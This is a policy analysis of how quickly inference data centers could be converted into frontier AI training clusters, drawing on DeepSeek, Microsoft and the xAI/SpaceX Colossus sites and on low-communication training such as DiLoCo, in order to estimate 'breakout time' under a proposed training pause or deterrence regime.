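# Converting Inference Data Centers into Clusters for Frontier Training

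## Inference fleets, training clusters and breakout time

AI companies use their data centers mainly for training and inference. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers (often trillions of them) that determine how it responds, to make the model more capable. Inference runs a finished model to answer requests from people or from programs working through long tasks. Both need large numbers of the same specialized chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), an economic analysis of a pause in AI development, treats customers and research as competing for a single stock of chips, so a chip used for one is unavailable to the other.

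A company, or a government that had taken charge of one, could stop serving customers and use its inference chips for training instead. Conversion here means turning inference sites into one cluster that can train a new frontier model, roughly one at least as good as the best existing model.

The inference fleet is already large. McKinsey's *The future of AI workloads* puts worldwide data center demand in 2025 at 20.9 gigawatts for inference and 23.1 for training, and projects 93.3 for inference and 62.2 for training in 2030. If the projection is about right, inference will use 50% more power than training that year.

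### What happens to a request

These chips are accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs, which are built for AI arithmetic. Engineers count that arithmetic in FLOP (floating-point operations), each a single addition or multiplication. Fleets mix chips of different strengths, so analysts often express their size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. Each processor has high-bandwidth memory beside it, made of stacked chips that hold the model's weights and supply them far faster than ordinary memory could. A large model doesn't fit in one accelerator's memory, so operators spread it over a group of them.

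Accelerators sit in servers and servers sit in racks, which are tall metal cabinets. Three networks matter here:

- The scale-up network joins the accelerators within one rack or pod (a set of racks wired as a unit). Its links are fast enough for the group to work on one model almost as if it were one big chip.
- The backend network joins racks to each other at high bandwidth. Its main use is synchronizing training.
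- The frontend network is the ordinary data center network, which carries requests, replies, stored data and model files.

When someone asks a chatbot to explain a clause in a lease, the question arrives over the frontend network as a few kilobytes of text. Software splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and sends it to a group of accelerators that holds a copy of the model. In the first stage, called prefill, the group processes the whole question at once and keeps the intermediate results in memory. In the second, called decoding, it produces the reply one token at a time, reading the weights from memory again for each token. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that prefill is limited mainly by computing speed and decoding mainly by memory bandwidth. Operators therefore batch many people's requests together,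 so that one reading of the weights serves them all. The reply then goes back over the frontend network.

Inside the group, traffic is heavy, because the accelerators swap partial results at every layer of the model for every token. Between groups there is very little. A second copy of the model in the next rack, busy with other people's questions, needs nothing from the first. An operator can add copies by the thousand, in other buildings or on other continents, and if one copy fails the rest carry on. (Some operators run prefill and decoding on separate groups and have to move the intermediate results across, so the traffic between racks isn't always close to zero.)

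### What happens in a training step

Training begins with the same operation. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on many GPUs, divides each step into three parts. In the forward pass, the model predicts each next token in a batch of text, and comparing its predictions with the real text measures the error. The backward pass then works back through the layers and computes a gradient for each weight, which is how a small change in that weight would affect the error. A model with a trillion weights therefore yields a trillion gradients at every step. Finally, an optimizer uses the gradients to shift all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and the next step starts from the new weights.

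One group of accelerators would need decades to finish a frontier run this way. Developers therefore run many copies of the model side by side and give each a different share of the batch, which engineers call data parallelism. Each copy computes its own gradients, g₁ for the first, g₂ for the second and so on. With n copies the update is:

new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the shift. Training needs a network because the sum in the brackets requires a contribution from every copy, and every copy needs the result before it can start the next step. If each copy applied only its own gradients, the copies would hold different weights after a single step, and the developer would end up with n separate models, each trained on a small fraction of the data. The copies therefore combine their gradients at the end of every iteration,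 as Narayanan's *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters* describes. In a large cluster, most of that exchange has to cross the backend network.

JAX's *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training* notes that under pure data parallelism, the forward pass needs no communication. Accelerators exchange gradients during the backward pass, and a cluster can send the gradients for one layer while it computes those for another. Communication becomes the bottleneck only when it takes longer than the computation. Accelerators then sit idle, which lowers utilization, the share of their peak arithmetic that a training run uses (technically, model FLOP utilization). A cluster at 20 percent utilization takes twice as long over the same run as one at 40 percent.

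Training requires so much more traffic between chips than inference does that Scher and Thiergart suggest a control based on the difference. Chips would be placed in tightly connected groups of, say, 128, whose outside links could carry inference tokens but not training gradients.

The steps above describe pretraining, in which a model learns by predicting enormous amounts of text. Developers now follow it with a good deal of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is trained to repeat what scored well. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* recounts that OpenAI used it to build step-by-step reasoning into its o1 model in 2024. Each attempt is called a rollout, and generating rollouts is inference, so an inference site can do that part of training without conversion. The weight updates that follow still require gradients and synchronization. This overlap makes inference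 and training harder to distinguish, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction may stop being a reliable boundary for regulators.

### Breakout time, nuclear and otherwise

In nuclear arms control, "breakout" commonly means the time a country would need to produce enough fissile material for one bomb. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) explains that the estimate appeals to policymakers because it sets a time frame for intervention. The 2015 deal with Iran limited centrifuges and uranium stocks to keep breakout time at a year or more for a decade. By May 2025, long after the deal had broken down, the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated it at "probably less than one week", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026).

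The idea carries over because the equipment has two uses in both cases. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for a power station can go on to enrich it for a weapon, and many accelerators that serve a model can also train one. For AI, breakout time is the time from permitted activity to a finished prohibited model, and it has two parts:

breakout time = conversion time + length of the training run

Conversion time starts with the order to convert and stops when the cluster sustains a frontier training run. It covers freeing the accelerators from customers, any moving and rewiring, and commissioning, which is the testing, repairing and tuning of an installed cluster until it can sustain a large run. The run itself then takes:

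length of run = total FLOP / (number of accelerators × peak FLOP per second of each × utilization)

Conversion time and training time are best kept separate because a violator can shorten one by lengthening the other. Suppose a hypothetical country could rewire its whole inference fleet in 120 days and then finish a training run in 90, for a breakout time of 210 days. The best-connected half of the fleet could be ready in 20 days and finish the run in another 180, for a total of 200. If the country instead left the whole fleet as it was and accepted half the utilization, it could start almost at once and finish in about 180 days. In this example, the most thorough conversion gives the slowest breakout. A long conversion time therefore doesn't guarantee a long breakout time, and a short conversion can still be followed by months of training.

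The second equation also implies that breakout time shrinks as fleets grow, even if conversion methods don't improve. Gan models a related effect for a pause between two rival countries, assuming that compute doubles every six months. Both countries have reason to keep to the pause only while each has at least 6.9 months to act on a secret advance by the other, and growing compute uses up that margin in just under 19 months. These figures rest on assumed payoffs, so they aren't forecasts, but they give a sense of scale. A conversion time of two weeks would add little to a margin of about seven months, while one of eight months could provide the whole margin by itself.

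The nuclear comparison has limits that affect how to read any estimate of AI breakout time. The one-year breakout estimate for Iran covered only the production of fissile material. When the deal was negotiated, US intelligence separately estimated that making a weapon would take about a year, though it assumed that Iran could do much of this work while producing the material. An AI breakout time likewise covers only the time to produce a finished model, not what its owner does with it next. The one-year breakout estimate also assumed that Iran would use its declared facilities, although US officials thought covert ones more likely, as the Congressional Research Service notes. Conversion times for known commercial sites similarly leave out chips in hidden buildings.

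*AI Breakout Time*, a September 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, uses the term differently, for the time it would take to get from permitted capabilities to gravely dangerous ones, and recommends keeping that at two to three years. It points out that a capable model helps its developers build the next one, whereas having half a bomb's worth of enriched uranium doesn't speed up production of the other half. The post's breakout time covers research as well as computing, so it isn't comparable with the one defined above.

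### The deterrence proposal behind the question

Much of the interest in AI breakout goes back to March 2025, when Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang described a regime they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They assume that no major power would let a rival build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and use it to dominate everyone else. Other powers would disrupt the project first, by means ranging from covert tampering with training runs to physical strikes on data centers, and the expectation of such attacks should discourage the attempt.

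MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) classifies the proposal as an adaptation of it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, prefer to compare MAIM to the US effort to stop Iran's nuclear program. They argue that mutual assured destruction relies on retaliation after an attack, while MAIM relies on preemption. If they're right, timing matters a great deal, because preemption, unlike retaliation, has to happen before the project finishes.

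It also has to target the right projects, which requires distinguishing destabilizing AI work from tolerated AI work. The proposal mainly draws its red line at "intelligence recursion", which Hendrycks and Khoja define as fully autonomous AI research and development, as opposed to today's AI-assisted research. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that an appendix to the proposal lists critical capabilities such as highly sophisticated cyberattack and expert-level virology. MIRI considers all of these criteria too vague to monitor. Software development by autonomous AI would be acceptable and a decisive cyberweapon would not, but the essay describes the "breakout" distance between them as extremely short. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that deterrence has often worked with ambiguous lines. They also say that in most projections a recursion would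 take months to years to reach superintelligence, not the days or weeks that one critic, David Abecassis, fears.

None of these lines separates training from inference. A fleet of AI systems doing autonomous research would spend much of its time on inference, so a state that took MAIM's red line literally would have to watch inference sites whether or not anyone could convert them to training. Conversion becomes the central problem when governments draw the line earlier, at the training run. MIRI wants earlier lines, such as the concentration of compute in data centers, because outsiders can monitor them. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys existing rules that use compute thresholds and finds that all of them attach duties to training compute and none to inference compute. A deterrence regime or agreement that followed this model would not cover inference fleets, so its margin of safety would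 depend on how fast their owners could convert them to training.

There are three views on converting inference data centers into clusters for frontier training. The first is that conversion would take days or weeks, because inference sites already have suitable accelerators and networks and the switch is mostly a matter of software. The second is that it would take many months, because most inference sites lack the backend network, the power or the chips for a frontier run and would need refitting. The third is that developers would not need to bring the accelerators together at one site, because they could use low-communication training (methods such as DiLoCo, in which groups of accelerators train separately and synchronize only occasionally) across dispersed sites.

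## The case that conversion takes days or weeks

The argument for fast conversion is that inference and training can use the same hardware. Both consist mostly of multiplying large matrices, so an operator can switch an Nvidia GPU from one to the other by loading a different program. Serving large models has also come to need networks like those in training clusters. Stojkovic, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Rearchitecting Datacenter Lifecycle for AI* that large-scale inference can involve fast communication among thousands of accelerators, which leads operators to install InfiniBand or RoCE networks, which training clusters also use. If a site has training chips on a training network, the operator can convert it by scheduling different jobs, without moving or rewiring anything, as at least one operator has done daily.

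### DeepSeek's nightly switch

That operator is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that published a description of its inference system around 1 March 2025. According to that description, which Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces, demand was high by day and low at night, so DeepSeek ran inference on all its nodes (servers with eight GPUs each) at peak hours and moved some of them to research and training at night.

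DeepSeek's training and inference were technically similar. It served its V3 and R1 models on the same type of chip it had trained them on, the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. It also used the same numerical precision for both jobs. The network was probably similar too, because these models are mixtures of experts, in which different blocks of weights handle different tokens. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token (DeepSeek-AI, 2024, *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*). DeepSeek spreads the experts over many nodes, so its inference servers must already have a fast network to exchange data while answering a question.

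DeepSeek's inference fleet was small. 智东西 (2025), a Chinese technology news outlet, reported that DeepSeek estimated one day's inference cost at $87,072. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, which works out to an average of 1,814 GPUs, or about 227 nodes. *How DeepSeek Did It* reports that the company trained V3 and R1 on a cluster of 2,048 GPUs, so the inference fleet was nearly as big as the training cluster. If a server leaves inference at night and returns by morning, the two changes can't take more than a few hours in total, or little of the night would be left for other work.

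### Fungible fleets and rented clusters

Microsoft makes a similar claim about a far bigger fleet. In October 2025 it told investors that it was building a "fungible fleet", meaning one with interchangeable machines, to handle pretraining, later stages of training, synthetic data generation and inference. On the January 2026 earnings call, finance chief Amy Hood said the company allocates GPUs first to its own products such as Copilot, then to research and development, with the rest going to customers of its Azure cloud. Microsoft had also shifted some capacity to Azure and earned revenue from it within the same quarter.

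This is weaker evidence than DeepSeek's. Microsoft didn't say how many machines it shifted or how long the shift took, and the capacity went to cloud customers, with no sign that any of it moved from serving to training. When Hood called the infrastructure "pretty fungible" in July 2026, she was talking about Azure's ability to run whichever model a customer picks. Microsoft reported on the same call that it had nearly halved the time between delivery and live use of new GPUs in its largest regions. That suggests it is getting better at putting machines to work, but doesn't show how long it takes to switch them between jobs. Microsoft also can't freely reassign all its GPUs, because it has sold some to its largest customers for the chips' entire useful life, and those customers may be the ones who choose between serving and training.

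Capacity also moved between companies in 2026. SpaceX, which merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February, began renting out GPUs on a large scale. Between May and October, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, signed deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, connects the first of these deals to a shortage of capacity for Claude's users. Anthropic had been counting usage between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time more heavily against subscribers' limits, to push demand into hours when it had spare capacity. DeepSeek had the same daily cycle in demand, and used the quiet hours for research. By November, SpaceX made more than half its money from renting compute to Anthropic and Google, while Musk sidelined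 internal projects such as Grok Imagine (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*).

SpaceX's machines first ran one developer's own AI work and then went to its rivals, which is roughly the reverse of conversion. But SpaceX could take machines back, because it can end the first agreement on 90 days' notice from January 2027, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that its cloud suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, could similarly put their own compute needs first. Startups offer servers in a smaller market. In December 2026, brokers described AI startups quietly looking for tenants for servers they no longer needed, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*.

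### The switch, step by step

Neither DeepSeek's account nor Microsoft's statements give the time for each step of a conversion, but file sizes and link speeds allow rough estimates. Suppose a company serves customers from 10,000 servers with eight GPUs each, all on a suitable network, and has trained large models elsewhere.

1. It drains customer traffic. The operator stops sending new requests to the site and lets replies in progress finish, which takes seconds or minutes for most of them. Tasks by AI agents can last for hours, but they consist of many short requests, so the operator can move them to another site or cut them off.

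2. It reassigns the machines. A scheduler, the software that decides which server runs which job, moves the servers from the inference pool to the training pool. Inside one company's cluster this takes minutes. If the servers come from another company, someone has to wipe them, reinstall the operating system and change network permissions, which could take anywhere from hours to a couple of days.

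3. It loads the training software. A package of 30 gigabytes reaches one server in under half a minute at 10 gigabits per second. With 10,000 servers fetching it at once from the same store, the step might take an hour. All this assumes that engineers have already run the program on this type of chip and network. If they haven't, adapting and tuning it could take days or weeks.

4. It stages the data. Text is compact. DeepSeek-AI trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which at four bytes each come to about 59 terabytes. A link of 100 gigabits per second carries that in 79 minutes, and training can begin before the last of it arrives. Video is far bulkier, and ten petabytes would need more than nine days on the same link.

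5. It starts the run, often from a checkpoint, a saved copy of an unfinished run. This holds the weights and also the optimizer's records, perhaps 14 bytes per weight in all. For a model with a trillion weights that is 14 terabytes, or 19 minutes on the same link. A checkpoint saved on a differently arranged cluster may need a few more hours of reformatting. A run that starts from scratch has random weights and nothing to copy.

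A well-prepared operator could therefore go from the order to the first training step within a day, while an unprepared one might need several weeks, mostly for software. Operators can also do much of the work in steps three to five in advance, while the site is still serving customers, because storing a training program and a few dozen terabytes of text hardly interferes with inference.

The larger cost is lost revenue. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, by Forlini's account, or about $127 million a day. A company that stopped serving would lose revenue on that scale and probably many of its customers. This gives companies a good commercial reason not to convert, but it wouldn't slow down a government that had already decided to convert.

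### From small jobs to one large run

After the first training step, the cluster still has to sustain a frontier run, and DeepSeek's practice is a less useful guide to that. Researchers can fill spare servers with short experiments, fine-tuning (brief training that adapts a finished model) or rollouts, each of which may need only a few servers and can stop before user traffic rises in the morning. A frontier run needs all its servers together for weeks or months.

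Size changes the problem partly because of breakdowns. If servers fail independently, and any failure interrupts the job, then:

average time between interruptions = average time between failures of one server / number of servers

If each server fails once a year, a job on four servers loses one about every three months, and a researcher may never see it happen. A job on 10,000 servers loses one every 53 minutes. Because the copies of the model in a training run wait for each other, one failure can halt the run until software swaps in a spare server and reloads the last checkpoint. An operator that hasn't automated this recovery will lose much of its computing time. Running inference gives operators little practice at it because the copies of the model work independently.

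The network matters more at this size too. Four spare servers can usually exchange gradients well enough wherever they are. A training run on thousands of servers needs high bandwidth across the whole site at once, but a network built for serving may be fast within each group of servers and slow between groups. Even DeepSeek's arrangement, which spreads experts over several nodes, needs fast links among the nodes that share a copy of the model, but not necessarily among all the nodes at the site.

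Mixed hardware sets a further limit, because a developer might be able to use only part of its fleet for a single training run. Forlini reports that Anthropic spent years building software that places its workloads on Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips. This lets a job go wherever there is room, but running one synchronized job across all of these chips is much harder than sending separate jobs to each.

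DeepSeek's case offers some evidence about whole fleets. Its serving nodes had the same type of GPU as its training cluster, and nearly the same number. If the network connecting them was also as good as the training cluster's, DeepSeek could probably have stopped serving and begun another run the size of V3's within days, because it had already debugged the software at that scale. A frontier run now takes far more computing than V3 did, and finding bad cables, weak GPUs and slow links takes up a larger share of the conversion on a bigger cluster. Even on this view, that work is a large part of why conversion might take weeks.

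### How much of the world's inference this covers

DeepSeek's fleet was a tiny part of total inference capacity. Stojkovic and colleagues give a maximum draw of 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s. At that rate, DeepSeek's 227 nodes would have drawn about 2.3 megawatts, roughly one part in 9,000 of the 20.9 gigawatts of inference demand that McKinsey estimates for 2025. Cooling and other overheads would raise that share only a little. Microsoft's fleet is large enough to matter on a world scale, but Microsoft hasn't shown that it can turn serving capacity into one training cluster.

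DeepSeek's fleet may also have been atypical. McKinsey's *The next big shifts in AI workloads and hyperscaler strategies* describes training and inference sites as "two radically different build archetypes". Training racks draw 100 to 200 kilowatts or more, and operators can put them in remote places with plenty of power. Inference racks draw 30 to 150 kilowatts and tend to sit near cities, close to users and stored data. About 70 percent of new core cloud campuses combine inference with general computing. Operators can also reuse older hardware for inference. The two power ranges overlap, so some inference racks draw as much power as training racks, but a large share of the inference fleet seems to differ from a training cluster in ways that software can't fix. Stojkovic and colleagues add that choices about power, cooling and networks made during construction constrain a site for a long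 time. The biggest unknown is how many inference sites have a suitable backend network.

The evidence for fast switching is best for companies that both train and serve models, but those companies may currently have the least to gain from it. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, with most going to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. If research and development took all the rest, shutting off every customer would have increased the compute available to Anthropic's researchers by at most half. Converting the fleets of companies that only serve models could add much more, but there is little sign that those fleets routinely switch to training.

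An agreement that banned frontier training and allowed inference would change this balance. Developers would have expensive training clusters sitting idle and customers willing to pay for them, so they would presumably use the clusters for inference, much as SpaceX has rented its machines to rivals. McKinsey estimates that training used slightly more power than inference in 2025, so former training clusters could then make up much of the permitted inference capacity. They would still have the right chips, their backend networks and staff who had run large jobs on them. Those sites could quite plausibly return to training within days unless the agreement required physical changes to the machines or their networks.

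## The case that conversion takes many months

People who expect conversion to take many months doubt whether thousands of servers that a company bought to serve customers would work together as one training cluster. They don't dispute that a single server can do both inference and training, as DeepSeek's nightly switch shows.

A developer designs a training cluster as a single machine. It usually buys one type of chip, installs the chips together and pays for a backend network that can carry gradients across the whole site. Much of the wiring at Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, where Elon Musk's xAI trained its Grok models, serves that purpose. According to notes by the supercomputing engineer Glenn Lockwood, each server of eight H100s there has eight 400-gigabit connections to the backend network and only one to the frontend network, and the backend switches form a three-layer tree. A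 company building only for inference could save money by leaving out much of the backend network.

Companies tend to add serving capacity in batches. Forlini reports that Anthropic's contracts with compute providers, worth $417 billion, start at different times in 2026 and 2027 and run for one to 20 years. Each batch can use a different chip in a different state, because copies of a finished model don't need to exchange data with each other. Such a fleet may have as much computing power on paper as a training cluster, but converting it would be closer to a construction project than a software change, because its owner would still have to buy switches, lay cable, perhaps move the chips, and then commission the result.

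### Three sites in Memphis

The main evidence for this view comes from xAI, which tried to join sites and gave up. The company enlarged Colossus 1 in batches. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) estimates that the site had 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s by February 2025, and that xAI added 30,000 B200s, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, that July. The total comes to 276,000 H100-equivalents drawing 340 megawatts. xAI then built Colossus 2 elsewhere in Memphis and bought a third building nearby in Southaven, Mississippi. According to Converge Digest, Musk said the third building would bring "our Colossus training compute" to about 2 gigawatts.

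On 12 June 2026 Bloomberg reported that SpaceX, by then xAI's owner, had planned to train its most advanced Grok models on three sites working together. According to The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, SpaceX ran into latency (delay) when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to two campuses more than 10 miles away, and aging network equipment made this worse. Colossus 1 also mixed chip generations, while the other two sites used Blackwell chips more uniformly. SpaceX concluded that the site was worth more as a rental.

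On 6 May, Anthropic announced that within the month it would use all of Colossus 1's computing capacity, more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. It said the capacity would directly benefit Claude Pro and Claude Max subscribers, and on the same day it doubled the five-hour usage limits on its programming tool, Claude Code, for most paid plans. Serving these users is inference. The announcement doesn't rule out training, but The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* also describes the use as primarily inference.

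SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), sets the price at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that this buys roughly 325,000 GPUs across the Colossus sites, not just Colossus 1. The two companies have since enlarged the deal to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. The 90-day notice period can't start before January 2027, so the contract doesn't let SpaceX reclaim any of the capacity before about April. A second agreement commits the rest until about the end of May, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). A government that ordered a conversion could presumably ignore the notice period.

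### Distance, bandwidth and old switches

The reported ten miles between the sites can't have been the main problem, because light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second and crosses 16 kilometers in 80 microseconds. The sites may be even closer. Baxtel's *xAI*, an entry in a data center directory, puts Colossus 1 at 8.12 miles from Colossus 2, though the ten-mile figure could be the length of the cable route. The entry also puts the Southaven building less than half a mile from Colossus 2, so the plan was to join Colossus 1 to two sites that are close to each other.

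Suppose that each training step takes 10 seconds and that each copy of the model fits within one site, so only gradients have to cross the city. Even if combining the gradients took 1,000 crossings one after another, the travel time would add 0.08 seconds, less than 1 percent of the step. Distance would slow training much more if a single copy were split between two sites, but engineers can avoid that by keeping each copy within one site.

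Bandwidth is a more likely cause. A model with a trillion weights has 2 terabytes of gradients at two bytes each. Even if each site first adds up its own gradients, it has to send about that much to the other site at every step. A connection of 1 terabit per second would need 16 seconds for this, longer than the step itself. Forty channels of 400 gigabits per second would need one second, and much of the transfer could happen while the accelerators were still computing. One pair of fibers can carry that many channels on different wavelengths of light, so SpaceX could have bought enough bandwidth. The Next Web's account doesn't give the capacity that SpaceX installed.

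The switches may explain why the report mentions latency and old equipment together. In Ethernet networks for training, a switch commonly avoids losing data by sending a pause signal when its memory fills up. Over 16 kilometers, the signal takes 80 microseconds to reach the sender, and data already in transit keeps arriving for another 80 microseconds. At 400 gigabits per second, the receiving switch needs 8 megabytes of free memory per channel, or 320 megabytes for forty channels. Switches for use inside a building often have only 100 or 200 megabytes for all their ports, which is plenty for the short cables there. When the memory runs out, the switch either drops data or stops the sender too early, and both look like latency to the people running the job.

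xAI only started building the site in April 2024, so "unsuitable" may describe this equipment better than "aging." If so, SpaceX could probably have fixed the connection by buying more channels and replacing the switches at each end, without rewiring a hall of 200,000 GPUs. That might well take months, mostly waiting for fiber and equipment, but it is a much smaller job than building a backend network where none exists.

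### Mixed chips in a synchronized run

Mixed chip generations can't cause latency, but they can waste a great deal of computing. If all chips get equal shares of the batch, the fast ones finish each step early and wait for the rest:

speed of run = number of chips × speed of the slowest type

At Colossus 1 alone, this loss would be moderate. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, and Epoch AI counts it as one H100-equivalent. Only the 30,000 B200s differ much, at about 2.5 H100-equivalents each. If every chip got an equal share of the work, the site's 230,000 chips would perform like 230,000 H100s instead of 276,000, a loss of 17 percent.

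Joining Colossus 1 to a newer site could make a training run slower than using the newer site alone. A hypothetical neighbor with 200,000 Blackwell chips would by itself match 500,000 H100s. If Colossus 1 were added and every chip got an equal share of the work, all 430,000 chips would run at the pace of an H100, so the combined cluster would match only 430,000 H100s.

Giving each chip work in proportion to its speed would solve this. A Blackwell chip would process 2.5 times as much text per step, and the training program would weight each model copy's gradients by the amount of text that copy processed. The combined cluster would then equal up to 776,000 H100s, 55 percent more than the newer site alone. The B200s at Colossus 1 come in racks where up to 72 GPUs share a scale-up network, compared with eight in an H100 server, so the best way to divide the model differs between them. Blackwell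 chips can also calculate in a 4-bit number format that the older chips lack. Engineers would therefore need to tune two versions of the training program and keep them synchronized, which might take weeks or a few months but doesn't require new hardware.

Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used* attributes a much larger loss to the mixture of chips. Citing a report by the Korean investment bank Mirae Asset Securities, it blames the mixture for a utilization of 11 percent, compared with 40 percent or more at Meta and Google, and calls the effect "exponential" at 220,000 chips. The effect isn't exponential, because each step waits for the slowest type of chip whether there are 200 chips or 200,000. Random slowdowns do become more common as a cluster grows, but they affect uniform clusters too. A 17 percent loss would lower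 utilization from 40 percent to 33, not 11.

The 11 percent figure covers xAI's whole fleet of around 500,000 GPUs, not just Colossus 1, according to The Information, whose source saw an internal memo. Even if Colossus 1's 230,000 GPUs had sat idle, the other 270,000 would have averaged only about 20 percent, half of what a researcher at a rival called hard to exceed. So utilization was poor at xAI's newer, more uniform sites too. Instead of mixed hardware, The Information points to how bursty training work is, with chips standing idle while researchers study results. The figure is still discouraging for conversion, because xAI had trained models for years and used only a ninth of its GPUs' power.

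### What SpaceX stood to gain by fixing it

Colossus 1 could train models by itself. According to Epoch AI's timeline, xAI was running jobs on more than 150,000 GPUs there in February 2025, and xAI used the site as a cluster of 200,000 GPUs for Grok 4's reinforcement learning. But SpaceX failed to combine it with other sites. Colossus 1 now runs inference for Anthropic's customers, and if its backend network is still in place, it must be one of the easiest large inference sites to turn back to training.

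SpaceX also had little reason to persist. Ji reports in *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* that Musk wrote he was willing to lease the site because training had already moved to Colossus 2. According to the prospectus, Grok 5 was training there. The Southaven building wasn't due to start operating until February 2026, so SpaceX can't have spent much more than three months on a working three-site cluster before it signed the lease.

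The rent of $1.25 billion a month for 325,000 GPUs averages about $3,850 per GPU. At that rate, Colossus 1 would rent for nearly $900 million a month. Keeping it empty for four months of repairs would have cost about $3.5 billion in lost rent, more than a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate of the whole site's cost. Udinmwen reports that by November, Musk was warning engineers that they could be fired for wasting GPUs.

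The lease doesn't prove that the site was unfit for training, because SpaceX also rented out part of the more uniform Colossus 2. On 1 June, it told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that if Anthropic left, SpaceX could easily find other customers or use the capacity for its own models. SpaceX had an interest in saying so, since it was arguing that it didn't depend on Anthropic. A government determined to finish a prohibited model wouldn't care about the rent, and might have kept going where SpaceX stopped.

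Still, SpaceX had unusually good conditions. It owned all three sites, which were a few miles apart, and at least Colossus 1 had a network built for training. Its engineers had run some of the largest training jobs in the world. If these advantages weren't enough to get the sites working together within a few months, a converter with a dozen sites designed for serving, in different cities and under different owners, should expect much more trouble. We can't tell from this case how many months the work would take, because SpaceX never finished it.

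### Scattered sites and diverging hardware

Many inference sites are much farther apart than the ones in Memphis, partly because some customers want computing in their own region. Anthropic says that clients in finance, healthcare and government increasingly need this to meet legal requirements, and that its expanded deal with Amazon includes inference in Asia and Europe. Virginia and Frankfurt are about 6,500 kilometers apart, some 400 times the distance in Memphis, so a signal takes over 30 milliseconds each way. A thousand crossings in a row per training step would take more than half a minute. Bandwidth is also far scarcer across an ocean than across a city. An owner who wanted all those chips in one ordinary training cluster would have to move them.

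Training and inference hardware are also diverging. Some chip makers now design accelerators for inference alone, and operators often move older training chips to inference, as happened at Colossus 1 within two years of the site's opening. An agreement that banned frontier training would probably speed up this divergence. Former training clusters might make up most of the permitted capacity only at first. Operators who weren't allowed to train would have no commercial reason to pay for large backend networks at new sites, and after several years most of the fleet might be at sites built without them.

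## The case that dispersed sites can be used where they stand

Laying cable, replacing switches and moving racks are ways to make scattered accelerators work as one cluster. On the third view, their owner can skip this work, either by training one model across distant sites with low-communication methods or by having inference sites generate rollouts for reinforcement learning. A government that could rely on either approach might start a training run within days, though the run itself could take longer.

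### Training one model at several sites

The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, started from ordinary data parallelism but let each site take hundreds of steps alone between exchanges. One round works like this:

1. Every site starts with the same weights.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for, say, 500 steps. This is ordinary training, and the gradients travel only over the site's own network.
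3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. That leaves one number per weight, which records how far the weight moved.
4. The sites exchange these differences and average them.
5. A second optimizer, called the outer optimizer, uses the average to update the shared weights from step 1. Every site copies the result and starts the next round.

If the outer optimizer only subtracted the average difference, the result would be the plain average of the sites' weights. Douillard and colleagues found that this performed poorly, so their outer optimizer also keeps a running record of earlier updates (a technique called Nesterov momentum):

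record = μ × previous record + Δ

new weights = old weights − α × (Δ + μ × record)

Here Δ is the average difference from step 4, α is a learning rate and μ is a number below 1, such as 0.9. When successive rounds push a weight in the same direction, the record grows and the weight moves faster, while pushes in opposite directions mostly cancel.

In the main experiment, eight groups of accelerators trained a model with 150 million weights and exchanged data every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary data parallelism, which used the same compute and 500 times the communication. Increasing the number of groups from eight to 64 used eight times as much compute but lowered perplexity only to 14.96.

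DiLoCo reduces total traffic, but all of it comes in one burst while the accelerators wait. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) divides the weights into fragments, rounds each number to 4 bits, and sends the fragments at staggered times while training continues. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the combined reduction at a factor of 100 compared with ordinary data parallelism.

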